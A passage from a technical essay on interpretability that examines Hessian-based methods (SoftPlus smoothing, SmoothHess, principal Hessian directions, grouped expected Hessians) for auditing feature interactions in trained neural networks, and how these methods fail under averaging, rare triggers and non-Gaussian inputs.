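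s_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus, a smooth function, can replace the ReLU, and a larger β brings it closer to the ReLU. Janizek and colleagues replace the ReLUs after training and keep the weights, so they do not need to retrain. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* does the same, then restores the ReLUs after the analysis.

SoftPlus spreads the ReLU's jump in slope over a short interval. Its second derivative is a bump of height β/4 and area 1, which becomes narrower as β grows. Replacing the ReLU in max(0, x₁ + x₂) with SoftPlus at β = 10 makes every entry of the Hessian 2.5 at the origin but only 0.0005 at (0.5, 0.5). The average over standard Gaussian inputs is 0.28, which matches the exact value for the ReLU to two decimals. With β = 1, the average is only 0.18. A very large β makes the estimated average noisy, because nearly all the curvature falls on a few inputs. With 1,000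 sampled inputs, the standard error is about 0.02 at β = 10 and 0.22 at β = 1,000.

A more basic objection is that the result depends on how the network computes its function. The units max(0, z) and 0.1 · max(0, 10z) compute the same function, but replacing ReLU with SoftPlus makes the second ten times as curved at z = 0. If a network subtracts the second from the first, with z = x₁ + x₂, its output is always zero, but every entry of its SoftPlus Hessian at the origin is −22.5 when β = 10. Janizek and colleagues' objection to weight-based scores therefore also applies to their own treatment of ReLU networks.

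Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns in H-Sets and chose another replacement:

h(z) = 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0, and z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0

Here τ > 0 controls the smoothing. They call h differentiable, but as printed it jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0, and it levels off at 1 for large z instead of growing as a ReLU does. Their notation suggests that h is the slope of the function that replaces the ReLU. If so, the area under a single unit's computed curvature is 2 instead of 1, because automatic differentiation ignores the jump. Anyone using the method should check the code before interpreting the size of its Hessian entries.

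### Smoothing the output

SmoothHess, which Torop and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the network unchanged and smooths its output. Let δ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance C. (Torop and colleagues write Σ for this matrix, but here Σ is the covariance of the inputs.) The smoothed function is the average output over noisy copies of the input:

h(x) = E[f(x + δ)] = ∫ f(z) q(z − x) dz

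where q is the density of the noise. SmoothHess is the Hessian of h at a chosen point x₀. The order of operations matters here. Averaging the computed Hessians of f gives zero, while averaging the outputs first and then differentiating includes the kinks.

The derivation takes two steps. A ReLU network has a gradient almost everywhere, and that gradient is bounded, so we can take the first derivative inside the average:

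∇h(x) = E[∇f(x + δ)] = ∫ ∇f(z) q(z − x) dz

This is SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy inputs to get a cleaner picture of which inputs matter. We can't differentiate ∇f again, but we don't need to, because in the last integral x appears only in q. The gradient of q(z − x) with respect to x is C⁻¹(z − x)q(z − x), which gives

∇²h(x₀) = E[C⁻¹δ ∇f(x₀ + δ)ᵀ]

For smooth functions, this is a standard consequence of Stein's lemma. Torop and colleagues extend it to every function whose output changes at a bounded rate, which includes ReLU networks. They prove it by differentiating q twice and then converting the result into gradients.

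The sampling algorithm is short:

1. Draw n noise vectors δ₁, …, δₙ with covariance C.
2. Compute the gradient gₖ of the original network at each x₀ + δₖ.
3. Average the matrices C⁻¹δₖgₖᵀ.
4. Average the result with its transpose, because a Hessian is symmetric but a finite-sample estimate usually isn't.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the transpose without dividing by two, which doubles every entry. The equation in the main text is correct. The gradients from step 2 also give a SmoothGrad estimate with almost no extra computation.

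Torop and colleagues found that using −δₖ along with each δₖ can speed up convergence, because the two terms combine into C⁻¹δₖ(∇f(x₀ + δₖ) − ∇f(x₀ − δₖ))ᵀ/2 and any linear trend cancels exactly. The residual variant of pHd removes the trend for the same purpose.

Their sample bound applies to any piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. Let p be the number of inputs, and let ε and γ be at most 1. The largest absolute eigenvalue of the error exceeds ε with probability at most γ if

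n ≥ (4/ε²)(K√p + √(log(4/γ)/k))²

where K and k are positive constants that depend on the network and the noise. (The proof has two pairs of constants, and the theorem uses the pair that gives the larger n.) For a fixed accuracy, the number of gradients therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, and halving the error takes four times as many. The constants are unknown in practice, so the bound doesn't tell an auditor how large n should be. Repeating the estimate with fresh noise is a better guide.

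### SmoothHess and Li's matrix

Differentiating q twice gives a formula that uses only the network's outputs:

∇²h(x₀) = C⁻¹ E[f(x₀ + δ)(δδᵀ − C)] C⁻¹

Now set x₀ to the mean μ of the data and C to their covariance Σ. The noisy input x₀ + δ then has the same distribution as a Gaussian X with that mean and covariance, and δ becomes X − μ. Subtracting C inside the average has the same effect as subtracting the mean output from f, so the formula becomes

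Σ⁻¹ E[(f(X) − E f(X))(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹

This is the moment formula for Ψ. So SmoothHess at the data mean, with the data's covariance as its noise, is Li's principal Hessian matrix for the network under Gaussian inputs. With smaller noise, SmoothHess is Ψ for an artificial population close to x₀. The two scales are also connected. If the centers x₀ are themselves Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ − C, adding the noise brings the covariance back to Σ, so the local matrices average to Ψ. (This requires Σ − C to be a valid covariance matrix.)

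The equivalence follows directly from the two identities, but no paper seems to state it, and Torop and colleagues do not cite Li. The formula appears in several fields. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (2026) uses it in optimization, and *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the data version to choose which inputs a network model needs.

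Because of this equivalence, the statistical tools developed for pHd also work locally. An auditor can query the network at points drawn from a Gaussian around a single patient's record, treat the outputs as data, and apply Li's tests or the sparse penalty of Tang and colleagues. The covariance is known exactly because the auditor chose it.

Access to gradients reduces the number of samples needed to estimate Ψ accurately. For max(0, x₁ + x₂), the off-diagonal entry of Ψ is 0.28. With 1,000 standard Gaussian draws, the standard error of its estimate is 0.046 using centered outputs, 0.025 using residuals and 0.013 using gradients. Using 500 draws and their reflections instead lowers the standard error of the gradient-based estimate to 0.010.

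An auditor who can see only outputs can use a formula from Ji, Li and Song (2026), in *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics*. With v standard Gaussian and noise width σ, they average

[f(x₀ + σv) + f(x₀ − σv) − 2f(x₀)] / (2σ²) · (vvᵀ − I)

A common shortcut, which uses vvᵀ in place of (vvᵀ − I)/2, is wrong even for quadratic functions. If a quadratic's true Hessian is H, the shortcut gives 2H plus a multiple of the identity matrix. This doubles the off-diagonal entries, so the ranking of pairs stays the same but the size of each interaction is wrong.

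### Tests of local fit

Torop and colleagues first compared SmoothHess with SoftPlus on a toy problem, Four Quadrant. The label is Kx₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to memorize the labels and measured the interaction at the origin. Equal noise in both directions gives each quadrant the same weight, so the correct value is the average, (5 + 3 + 12 − 10)/4 = 2.5.

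SmoothHess stayed close to 2.5 for noise variances from about 0.003 to 1. Below that range, it picked up small irregularities in the trained network. The SoftPlus Hessian reached 2.5 only in a narrow range of β, somewhere between 100 and about 3,000, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer could not have chosen the right β. Even the correct average of 2.5 doesn't match the interaction in any quadrant, and in one quadrant the interaction has the opposite sign.

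The larger experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small color photographs). For each test image x₀, the researchers built a quadratic approximation to the network from an estimated gradient and Hessian. They measured the approximation's mean squared error at random points within a distance ε of the image. SmoothHess combined with SmoothGrad had the lowest average error in all 18 settings (three data sets, two kinds of output and three values of ε). The table shows the errors for the score of the predicted class at ε = 1.

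| Approximation | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothHess and SmoothGrad | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.12 |
| SoftPlus Hessian and gradient | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.49 |
| Unsmoothed gradient alone | 0.067 | 0.060 | 5.0 |

Adding a Hessian greatly reduces the error on MNIST and FMNIST, so these networks have substantial curvature around the images. SmoothHess's advantage over SoftPlus is smaller, and for some CIFAR10 settings it is uncertain. At ε = 0.5, the average error for the class score is 0.022 for SmoothHess and 0.033 for SoftPlus, with standard errors of about 0.011 and 0.013 over the 100 test images. An image-by-image comparison might settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. Swish, another smooth replacement for the ReLU, did much worse on CIFAR10. At ε = 1, its quadratic approximation had an error of 7.9, more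 than the unsmoothed gradient alone. SmoothHess also had the lowest error at all three distances on ResNet101, a larger network.

This test favors SmoothHess because, like Ψ, it is the Hessian of the best quadratic approximation over a Gaussian population, here the noisy copies of the image. Tanaka (2026), in *Regression Functions as Fields on Covariate Space*, proves that for a smooth function the slope of this approximation is the average gradient. For a ReLU network that slope is SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together give the best quadratic fit over the noise, apart from the constant term, which Torop and colleagues fix at f(x₀). The noise and the test points also lie at similar distances from the image. The results therefore confirm that the estimator works on real networks, but they don't show that its largest entries identify the right pairs, because a matrix with many small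 false interactions could still fit well.

The other experiments have the same limitation. Torop and colleagues used the quadratic approximations to find small changes to an image that make the network misclassify it. SmoothHess with SmoothGrad was best or tied for best in 14 of 15 settings, but the gain over SmoothGrad alone was often small. On FMNIST with changes of size 0.5, accuracy fell to 46.8% with the Hessian and 49.3% without it.

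They also examined a network that predicts lung function from a recording of a patient's breath. In a recording with an early cough, the strongest interactions with the first half-second occurred where the cough had interrupted the airflow. This is plausible, but nobody knows which interactions the network had learned.

### Choosing the noise width

For a smooth function, reducing the noise brings SmoothHess closer to the ordinary Hessian. Ji and colleagues give the difference as order σ² if the function has enough derivatives. But a ReLU network has no useful Hessian to approach. As σ shrinks, the smoothed output converges to the network's own output, while the smoothed Hessian grows without limit on the kinks and goes to zero everywhere else. The table gives the value of every entry of SmoothHess for max(0, x₁ + x₂), with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each input.

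| σ | At (0, 0), on the kink | At (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) shows that if the network's gradient never exceeds L in length, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of at most L/σ, so no entry of SmoothHess can exceed L/σ in size. A cutoff for reporting interactions should take σ into account, because the same cutoff is much stricter at σ = 2 than at σ = 0.1.

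The width can also change an interaction's sign. In another toy problem, Nested Interactions, the label's x₁x₂ term has coefficient 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. Applying the output formula to the labels at the origin gives an interaction of 1.00 at σ = 0.1, −0.04 at σ = 0.4 and −4.8 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.4, an auditor would probably conclude that the inputs don't interact, even though the label includes their product everywhere. Torop and colleagues observed the same shift from about 1 toward −5 in a trained network, while the SoftPlus Hessian didn't show this shift at any β. This experiment is the closest they come to testing the method on known interactions. But the problem has only one pair of inputs, and that pair interacts, so the experiment can't show whether the method also reports pairs that don't.

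The width should depend on the auditor's question. For a global audit, the natural choice is C = Σ, which gives Ψ. For a local audit, the auditor can start from the size of change that matters, ε. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have a length close to σ√p, so setting σ = ε/√p tests the network at a distance of about ε. Torop and colleagues tried this value, three quarters of it and half of it, and chose three quarters by validation in all 18 settings. At one point they give the noise covariance as (r/√p)I for a radius r, but it should be (r²/p)I. For an MNIST image with r = 1, the printed covariance would give noise vectors a length of about 5.3 instead of 1.

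Adding equal noise to every input makes sense for pixels, which share a scale, but not for a patient's age and blood pressure. For inputs like these, the auditor can set each input's noise in proportion to its standard deviation, or use a small multiple of Σ as the noise covariance so that correlated inputs move together. Some Gaussian queries will still fall outside the range of real data.

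## Which learned interactions vanish when the Hessian is averaged?

With Gaussian inputs, the moment formula gives the true average of a network's mixed partial derivatives, including the curvature at a ReLU network's kinks. But that average can be zero even for inputs that the network multiplies together. For example, if f = x₁x₂x₃ with standard Gaussian inputs, the mixed partial for inputs 1 and 2 is x₃. Its positive and negative values cancel, so its average is 0 although its average square is 1. The other two pairs cancel in the same way, and Ψ is a matrix of zeros.

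### Only the degree-two part survives

We can use Hermite polynomials to identify which functions have this problem. In one variable, the first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. With several inputs, we multiply one polynomial per input and add the degrees, so x₁x₂ and x₁² − 1 have degree two and x₁x₂x₃ has degree three. Under the standard Gaussian distribution, different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, and every function with finite variance can be written as a weighted sum of them, called its Hermite expansion.

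For these inputs, the moment formula gives Ψ = E[f(X)(XXᵀ − I)]. The weights that multiply f are xᵢxⱼ off the diagonal and xᵢ² − 1 on it, which are the Hermite polynomials of degree two. All other terms in the Hermite expansion of f are uncorrelated with these weights and average to zero, so Ψ depends only on the degree-two part of that expansion.

Averaging the Hessian cancels every interaction in an odd function, one where f(−x) = −f(x). The weight xᵢxⱼ is the same at x and −x, while f has opposite values there, so the two contributions cancel and Ψ = 0. Since tanh is odd, so is a network of any depth that applies tanh to weighted sums without biases (added constants). For example, tanh(x₁ + x₂) has an interaction because its output levels off. Raising both inputs from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.56 less than the sum of the two separate changes, but pHd finds no curvature. Most real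 networks have biases, which make the cancellation partial. For tanh(x₁ + x₂ + 1), the off-diagonal entry of Ψ is −0.15.

Even functions can vanish too, as x₁x₂x₃x₄ does.

| f | Average mixed partial of x₁ and x₂ | Average square |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 0 | 1 |
| tanh(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₁x₂ if x₃ > 4, otherwise 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

Bruna and Hsu review some theory suggesting that networks rarely learn the interactions that Ψ misses. When a shallow ReLU network starts training on Gaussian data, its first gradient step reveals the principal Hessian directions of the target function. If the average Hessian is zero, the signal is much weaker. For a target with one relevant direction and p inputs, gradient descent that uses each example once needs on the order of p log p examples if the lowest Hermite term has degree two, and p² if it has degree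 three.

The same survey also gives reasons to doubt that this protects an auditor. Networks that reuse their training examples, as most do, can learn some of these targets from far fewer examples. A network can also learn high-degree terms by first learning low-degree ones. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term multiplies the previous one by a new input, and gradient descent can learn such "staircase" functions one step at a time. For this function, Ψ contains the pair (1, 2) but misses (1, 3) and (2, 3).

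### Rare interactions

The interaction in the last function in the table is hard to detect for a different reason. Its mixed partial is never negative, so nothing cancels, but a standard Gaussian x₃ exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 73% chance of containing no x₃ above 4. With function values alone, an auditor needs about 1.1 million queries before the entry is twice its standard error. Squaring the mixed partial doesn't help, because it is always 0 or 1 and squaring leaves those values unchanged.

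The auditor can widen the query distribution. If every input has standard deviation 4, x₃ exceeds 4 in 16% of queries and the average entry rises to 0.16, but that average describes a more extreme population than the original. Widening works less well when a trigger involves many inputs. If ten independent inputs must each exceed one standard deviation, only about one random query in 100 million meets the condition.

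### What a zero entry leaves open

If two inputs don't interact, their entry in Ψ is zero. An auditor can therefore treat a nonzero entry as proof of an interaction, as long as the estimate is accurate enough to exclude zero. However, a zero entry doesn't rule out an interaction.

The auditor can, however, measure how much of the output Ψ can't describe. Because Hermite terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

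Var(f) = ‖β‖² + ½‖Ψ‖² + R

Here β is the average gradient, ‖Ψ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Ψ, and R is the variance from terms of degree three and higher. For x₁x₂x₃, R is all of the variance. For tanh(x₁ + x₂), R is 11% of the variance, because a linear function explains the other 89%.

A large R doesn't prove that Ψ has missed an interaction, since x₁³ − 3x₁ has R = 100% but only one input. A small R means that whatever Ψ has missed contributes little to the output's variance over this population, but it doesn't rule out a rare interaction with serious consequences. For example, if we add the x₃ > 4 term to a network that computes x₁, R is only 0.003%.

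### Squares and local averages

The average square of a mixed partial equals Ψᵢⱼ² plus the variance of the mixed partial over the population, so it still registers interactions whose positive and negative values cancel in Ψ. It is harder to estimate because Stein's lemma has no counterpart for the average of a squared derivative, and the auditor must therefore estimate the Hessian separately at many inputs.

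Errors in those estimates also no longer cancel. If each local estimate has a standard error of 0.1, a pair that doesn't interact gets an average square of 0.01, no matter how many inputs the auditor uses. The auditor can instead make two independent estimates at each input and average their product. The errors then average to zero, but this takes twice as many queries. Averaging absolute values introduces the same bias, which has no equally simple correction.

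Using SmoothHess at many points gives a measure between the average Hessian and the average of its squared entries. If the noise has variance σ² in each input and the centers are drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 − σ², the noisy inputs have the original distribution. For x₁x₂x₃, the local entry for inputs 1 and 2 is the third coordinate of the center, so its average square is 1 − σ². More generally, when the mixed partial itself is expanded in Hermite polynomials, the average square of the local entries keeps a fraction (1 − σ²)ᵏ of the variance from terms of degree k. With σ = 0.5, this fraction is 75% for degree one and 32% for degree four. With σ = 1, there is a single center and only Ψ is left.

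### Averaging within groups

Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed the group expected Hessian as another compromise. They divide the data into M groups of nearby inputs with a standard clustering program, average the mixed partial within each group, and take absolute values only then:

score of pair (i, j) = Σₘ (share of inputs in group m) · |average of Hᵢⱼ in group m|

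With one group, this is the absolute value of the ordinary average. With one group per data point, it is the average absolute value. With an intermediate number of groups, the hope is that an interaction keeps its sign within a group while noise doesn't. The number of groups, M, is increased until the ranking of pairs stops changing much.

How the population is grouped matters as much as the number of groups. For x₁x₂x₃, splitting the population at x₃ = 0 gives the pair (1, 2) a score of 0.80, but splitting at x₁ = 0 gives it a score of 0. With 100 inputs, a split through the center that weights all inputs equally gives 0.08. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering ignores interactions when it measures distance. An auditor could split on each input in turn, regrouping the same Hessians each time. That would find x₁x₂x₃ but not x₁x₂x₃x₄, which requires a split involving two inputs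 at once.

Cui and colleagues train a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. They draw many sets of weights and compute each pair's score for each set, which gives a mean and a standard deviation. A pair counts as significant if its mean score is more than two standard deviations above zero.

The simulated data had eight inputs and seven interacting pairs out of 28 possible pairs. Across 100 data sets, the plain average missed two interactions whose positive and negative parts cancelled, while the average absolute value wrongly reported all 21 absent pairs as interactions. Using eleven groups gave the best overall trade-off between misses and false alarms. In a separate comparison at different noise levels, the grouped score ranked the true pairs higher on average than Neural Interaction Detection, a Shapley-based score and a lasso on all pairwise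 products did.

For three real data sets, the researchers shuffled the outcomes 500 times to destroy every real relationship, then counted how often each score still indicated an interaction. They used 10, 9 and 15 groups for the three data sets, in that order.

| False-positive rate | One group | Several groups | One group per data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
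| Bike sharing | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

Cui and colleagues describe the rates in the middle column as approximately the intended 5%, though the rate for housing is nearly double that. The significance rule doesn't guarantee 5%, because the score can never be negative and its mean is therefore above zero even for a pair with no interaction. If the group averages for such a pair are independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and equal size, the rule correctly reports nothing with one group but always reports an interaction with three or more equal groups. The errors in the experiment must have been far from independent across groups, and an auditor can't count on that in another network. Shuffling the outcomes is a safer way to set a cutoff, but it requires retraining.

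The bike-sharing data contain a realistic case of cancellation. Working days and other days have different peak hours, so the effect of a working day on rentals rises and falls during the day. The plain average missed this interaction. With nine groups, this interaction was the strongest in the data, scoring 0.337 (95% interval 0.253 to 0.421).

A further experiment added known interactions to the real data but used only one group, to avoid choosing M each time. The score matched or beat competing methods on two of the data sets and did worse on the third, which had only about 600 observations. These results are little evidence about grouping, because with a single group it could not help detect any of the added interactions.

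The researchers also trained an image classifier to recognize one combination of two digits, such as a 7 on the left and a 0 on the right. Some other training images kept one of these digits in place and changed the other, so neither digit was enough by itself. The strongest interaction between units in a late layer linked a unit for "7 on the left" to one for "0 on the right". This is good evidence that second derivatives can reveal a learned combination, although the interaction was between hidden units, not pixels.

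Cui and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently regular functions, the error in the grouped score is at most proportional to the network's prediction error. The constant of proportionality must grow as the groups shrink. Suppose the true relationship is additive and the network adds a ripple, ε sin(x₁/ε) sin(x₂/ε). Its predictions are wrong by at most ε, but the average absolute mixed partial is about 0.4/ε, which is 40 when ε = 0.01. In a group much wider than the ripple's wavelength, the positive and negative values of the mixed partial nearly cancel.

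The ripple is a false positive for Cui and colleagues, who are looking for interactions in the world, but not for an auditor, because the network does compute it. The high false-positive rates of absolute averages are therefore a less serious problem for an audit than they appear. But the ripple's effect on the output is tiny, so the auditor also needs a measure of size. The four-point contrast provides one, since here it can't exceed 4ε.

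*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* questions whether current methods can train a Bayesian network accurately enough. An auditor of a finished network can avoid this problem by computing its group averages directly. The only remaining uncertainty comes from sampling the inputs, and more queries reduce it.

### Methods that find directions instead

Other statistical methods can recover what pHd misses, but most of them look for directions. Cook and Li's iterative Hessian transformation repeatedly multiplies the least-squares slope β by the moment matrix. Its main advantage comes when the inputs aren't Gaussian. In one simulation with 200 observations, Y was X₁ + X₂²/2, and the spread of an irrelevant input, X₄, depended on X₂. The second pHd direction was almost entirely X₄, while the iterative method found X₁ and X₂.

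With Gaussian inputs, the method can't recover a lost interaction, because all its directions lie in the space spanned by β and the residual-based Hessian matrix, as Cook and Li (2004) show. If that matrix is zero, the method can find only β. For tanh(x₁ + x₂), β is (0.48, 0.48), the same as for the linear function 0.48(x₁ + x₂). For x₁x₂x₃, β is also zero, so the method finds no directions.

A more reliable way to find directions is to average the outer product of the gradient with itself:

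Γ = E[∇f(X)∇f(X)ᵀ]

For any direction v, vᵀΓv is the average square of the slope along v, so positive and negative slopes can't cancel. Bruna and Hsu explain that, under weak conditions, Γ recovers every direction of the multi-index model, even if the inputs aren't Gaussian. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, show that Γ can recover these directions before the model predicts well. They study polynomial targets with inputs of −1 or +1, fit a standard kernel regression, and compute Γ from the fit. If the target has degree four but its terms up to degree two involve every relevant direction, slightly more than p² examples suffice to find them, while accurate prediction needs on the order of p⁴.

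However, Γ doesn't identify interactions. With standard Gaussian inputs, it is the identity matrix for both x₁x₂x₃ and the additive function ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²). Its off-diagonal entries don't identify interactions either, because the entry for inputs 1 and 2 is 1 for the additive function x₁ + x₂ and 0 for x₁x₂.

An auditor can still use Γ to reduce the computation the search needs. An input with a zero on the diagonal of Γ has no effect on the output, so it can't interact with anything. And if Γ shows that the network depends on only k directions, the auditor can compute each local Hessian from gradient differences along those k directions instead of all p inputs, then convert the result back into interactions between pairs of inputs.

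### Why transforming the output is unsafe

Bruna and Hsu describe a standard fix for multi-index models, applying pHd to a transformed output T(Y). For example, z³ − 3z has an average second derivative of 0, but its square has an average second derivative of 36, so pHd can find the direction after squaring. *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency* (Prendergast and Garnham, 2014) reports much better results from least squares and sliced inverse regression after similar transformations.

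This is safe for finding directions because T(f(x)) can't depend on any combination of inputs that f ignores. It isn't safe for finding pairs. By the chain rule, the mixed partial of T(f) is

T′(f) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ + T″(f) · ∂f/∂xᵢ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

The second term can be nonzero whenever T is curved and both inputs matter, even if they don't interact. For example, squaring the additive function x₁ + x₂ gives x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², so the auditor would report an interaction that the original network doesn't have.

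Squaring the response can also miss a real interaction. The square of x₁x₂x₃ is x₁²x₂²x₃², for which Ψ has 2 in the three diagonal entries and 0 everywhere else. The auditor would learn that all three inputs matter but would still find no interacting pairs. Interaction pursuit is safer because it uses the squared response only to shortlist inputs. An additive input can get onto the shortlist, but the regression that follows can reject its pairs.

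## What goes wrong when the inputs are not Gaussian?

Li's moment formula gives the average Hessian when the inputs are Gaussian, but real inputs usually aren't. Incomes are skewed, pixel brightness is bounded, and blood type is categorical. With such inputs, the formula can indicate an interaction in a linear function or fail to detect one in a function that multiplies its inputs. Whether this affects an audit depends on how the auditor estimates Ψ.

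### Three routes to the average Hessian

A statistician who has only pairs (X, Y) must apply the moment formula to the data, which requires Gaussian inputs. An auditor with a smooth network can instead compute the input Hessian at each data point and average the results. Each derivative is exact whatever the input distribution, so the errors worked out below don't affect this average. The auditor can also draw inputs from a Gaussian, run the network on them and apply the moment formula to the outputs. Stein's lemma then holds by construction, even for a ReLU network.

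| Route | Population that Ψ describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moment formula on data | The data, if they are Gaussian | False and missed interactions otherwise |
| Differentiation at data points | The data | Needs a smooth network |
| Moment formula on Gaussian queries | A Gaussian | Queries may not resemble real inputs |

The weakness of Gaussian queries gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each pixel of a scanned form is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. A Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance falls outside 0 to 1 in 32% of draws. With 100 independent pixels, the chance that all of them fall in range is about 3 in 10¹⁷. Training never constrained the network's output on out-of-range queries, so interactions that no real form would trigger may dominate Ψ.

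### An interaction in a linear function

Let X₁ be standard Gaussian and X₂ = X₁² − 1 + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance 2. The data then scatter around a parabola. The two inputs are uncorrelated, and X₂ has variance 4. Now take f = x₁, which has no interaction and no curvature. The off-diagonal entry of the weighted moment matrix is

M₁₂ = E[X₁ · X₁X₂] = E[X₁²(X₁² − 1)] = 3 − 1 = 2

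Dividing by the variances, 1 and 4, gives an interaction of 0.5. The diagonal entries are zero, so the formula returns the same matrix as it would for ½x₁x₂ with Gaussian inputs. More data doesn't help, because the estimate converges to 0.5.

Leeb (2013), in *On the Conditional Distributions of Low-Dimensional Projections from High-Dimensional Data*, lists the two properties that pHd requires of the inputs. Given the value of a relevant direction, any other combination of inputs must have an average that is linear in that value and a variance that doesn't depend on it. On the parabola, the average of X₂ given X₁ is X₁² − 1, which isn't linear. Leeb also notes that if the conditional averages are linear in every direction and the conditional variance is constant in even one, the inputs must be Gaussian.

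The sparse penalized estimator uses the same moment formula, so it makes the same error. Tang and colleagues try to relax the Gaussian assumption for quadratic functions, with coefficients θₖ on the inputs and βₖₗ on their products. If the inputs have mean zero and Z = Σ⁻¹X, the formula's entry for inputs i and j is the sum of all terms θₖE[XₖZᵢZⱼ] and βₖₗCov(XₖXₗ, ZᵢZⱼ). They impose two conditions:

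- C1: E[XᵢXⱼXₖ] = 0 for all i, j and k, including repeated ones. This removes every θ term.
- C2: Cov(XₖXₗ, ZᵢZⱼ) is nonzero only when k and l are the same two inputs as i and j, and is always nonzero then. This leaves only the term with βᵢⱼ.

When both conditions hold, the formula gives a nonzero entry for exactly the pairs whose product appears in f. The parabola violates C1 because E[X₁²X₂] = 2. Tang and colleagues point out that C1 is unnecessary if the analyst first removes the linear effects, and the residual variant of pHd correctly returns 0 for f = x₁.

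Removing the linear trend is not enough when f is additive but curved. For f = x₁³ on the same data, the true interaction is still zero, but the formula gives 3 when applied to the response and 1.5 when applied to the residuals. Even a least-squares fit of all squares and products, which doesn't use the Gaussian formula, gives 0.75, because X₁X₂ equals X₁³ − X₁ plus noise and so can substitute for the missing cubic term.

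### Heavy tails

Tang and colleagues state that elliptical distributions satisfy C1 and C2. Like the Gaussian, these distributions have elliptical contours of equal density, but their tails may be heavier or lighter. We can test the claim with the t distribution, a common heavy-tailed example.

A t-distributed vector with mean zero is a Gaussian vector G, with covariance Σ, multiplied by an independent random scale √W, where W averages 1. All the inputs share the same scale, so extreme values tend to occur together. Let c = E[W²], which is 1 for a Gaussian and (8 − 2)/(8 − 4) = 1.5 for a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. Each fourth moment of X is c times the corresponding moment of G. For f = xᵀBx, where B is symmetric, the Gaussian fourth moments therefore give

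E[f(X)XXᵀ] = c(2ΣBΣ + tr(BΣ)Σ)

The mean of f is tr(BΣ). Subtracting tr(BΣ)Σ gives M, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ on both sides gives

Σ⁻¹MΣ⁻¹ = 2cB + (c − 1)tr(BΣ)Σ⁻¹

The correct answer is 2B. The factor c in the first term only changes the size of the interactions, but the second term can add a false interaction wherever Σ⁻¹ has a nonzero off-diagonal entry. For example, if f = x₁² and the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, then tr(BΣ) = 1 and the off-diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ is −2/3, so the formula gives an interaction of 0.5 × (−2/3) = −1/3.

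This contradicts the claim about elliptical distributions. C1 holds by symmetry, but C2 fails because it requires Cov(X₁², Z₁Z₂) to be zero, and the covariance is −1/3. Tang and colleagues also describe functions with few nonzero β's as a favorable case, but the problem occurs even for f = x₁², which has only one. Using residuals from a linear fit doesn't help either, because x₁² is uncorrelated with both inputs, so the fit removes only its mean.

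The extra term can also cancel a real interaction. With the same inputs, f = 4x₁² + x₁x₂ has tr(BΣ) = 4.5, and the formula's entry is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, although the mixed partial is 1 everywhere. The error can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose 100 inputs have a joint t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom and form 50 pairs, with correlation 0.5 within each pair and none between pairs. For the sum of all 100 squares, tr(BΣ) = 100, so the formula gives an interaction of −33 for each of the 50 pairs, although none of them interact.

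The directions are much less sensitive to heavy tails. Multiplying the last formula by Σ, as Li's method does, gives 2cBΣ + (c − 1)tr(BΣ)I, where I is the identity matrix. Adding a multiple of I shifts every eigenvalue equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. For f = x₁², the eigenvalues become 3.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 0, and the leading direction is still x₁ alone. So Li's plots would be correct even though the interaction is false, but a test for the number of real directions could count the 0.5 as curvature.

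### Independent inputs

If the inputs are independent, and not merely uncorrelated, the formula never reports a false pair. Suppose f = a + b, where a does not depend on xᵢ and b does not depend on xⱼ, and every input has mean zero. Independence gives

E[a(X)XᵢXⱼ] = E[Xᵢ] · E[a(X)Xⱼ] = 0

The same argument works for b. Σ is diagonal, so multiplying by its inverse can't create an off-diagonal entry. Tang and colleagues are therefore right that their method can find pairs among independent inputs. Skewed inputs violate C1, because E[Xᵢ³] isn't zero, but this violation affects only the diagonal of Ψ.

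The formula can still give the wrong size for a real interaction. Suppose f = x₁³x₂, where the inputs are independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, so each has variance 1. The mixed partial is 3x₁², which averages 3, but the formula gives E[X₁⁴]E[X₂²] = 1.8.

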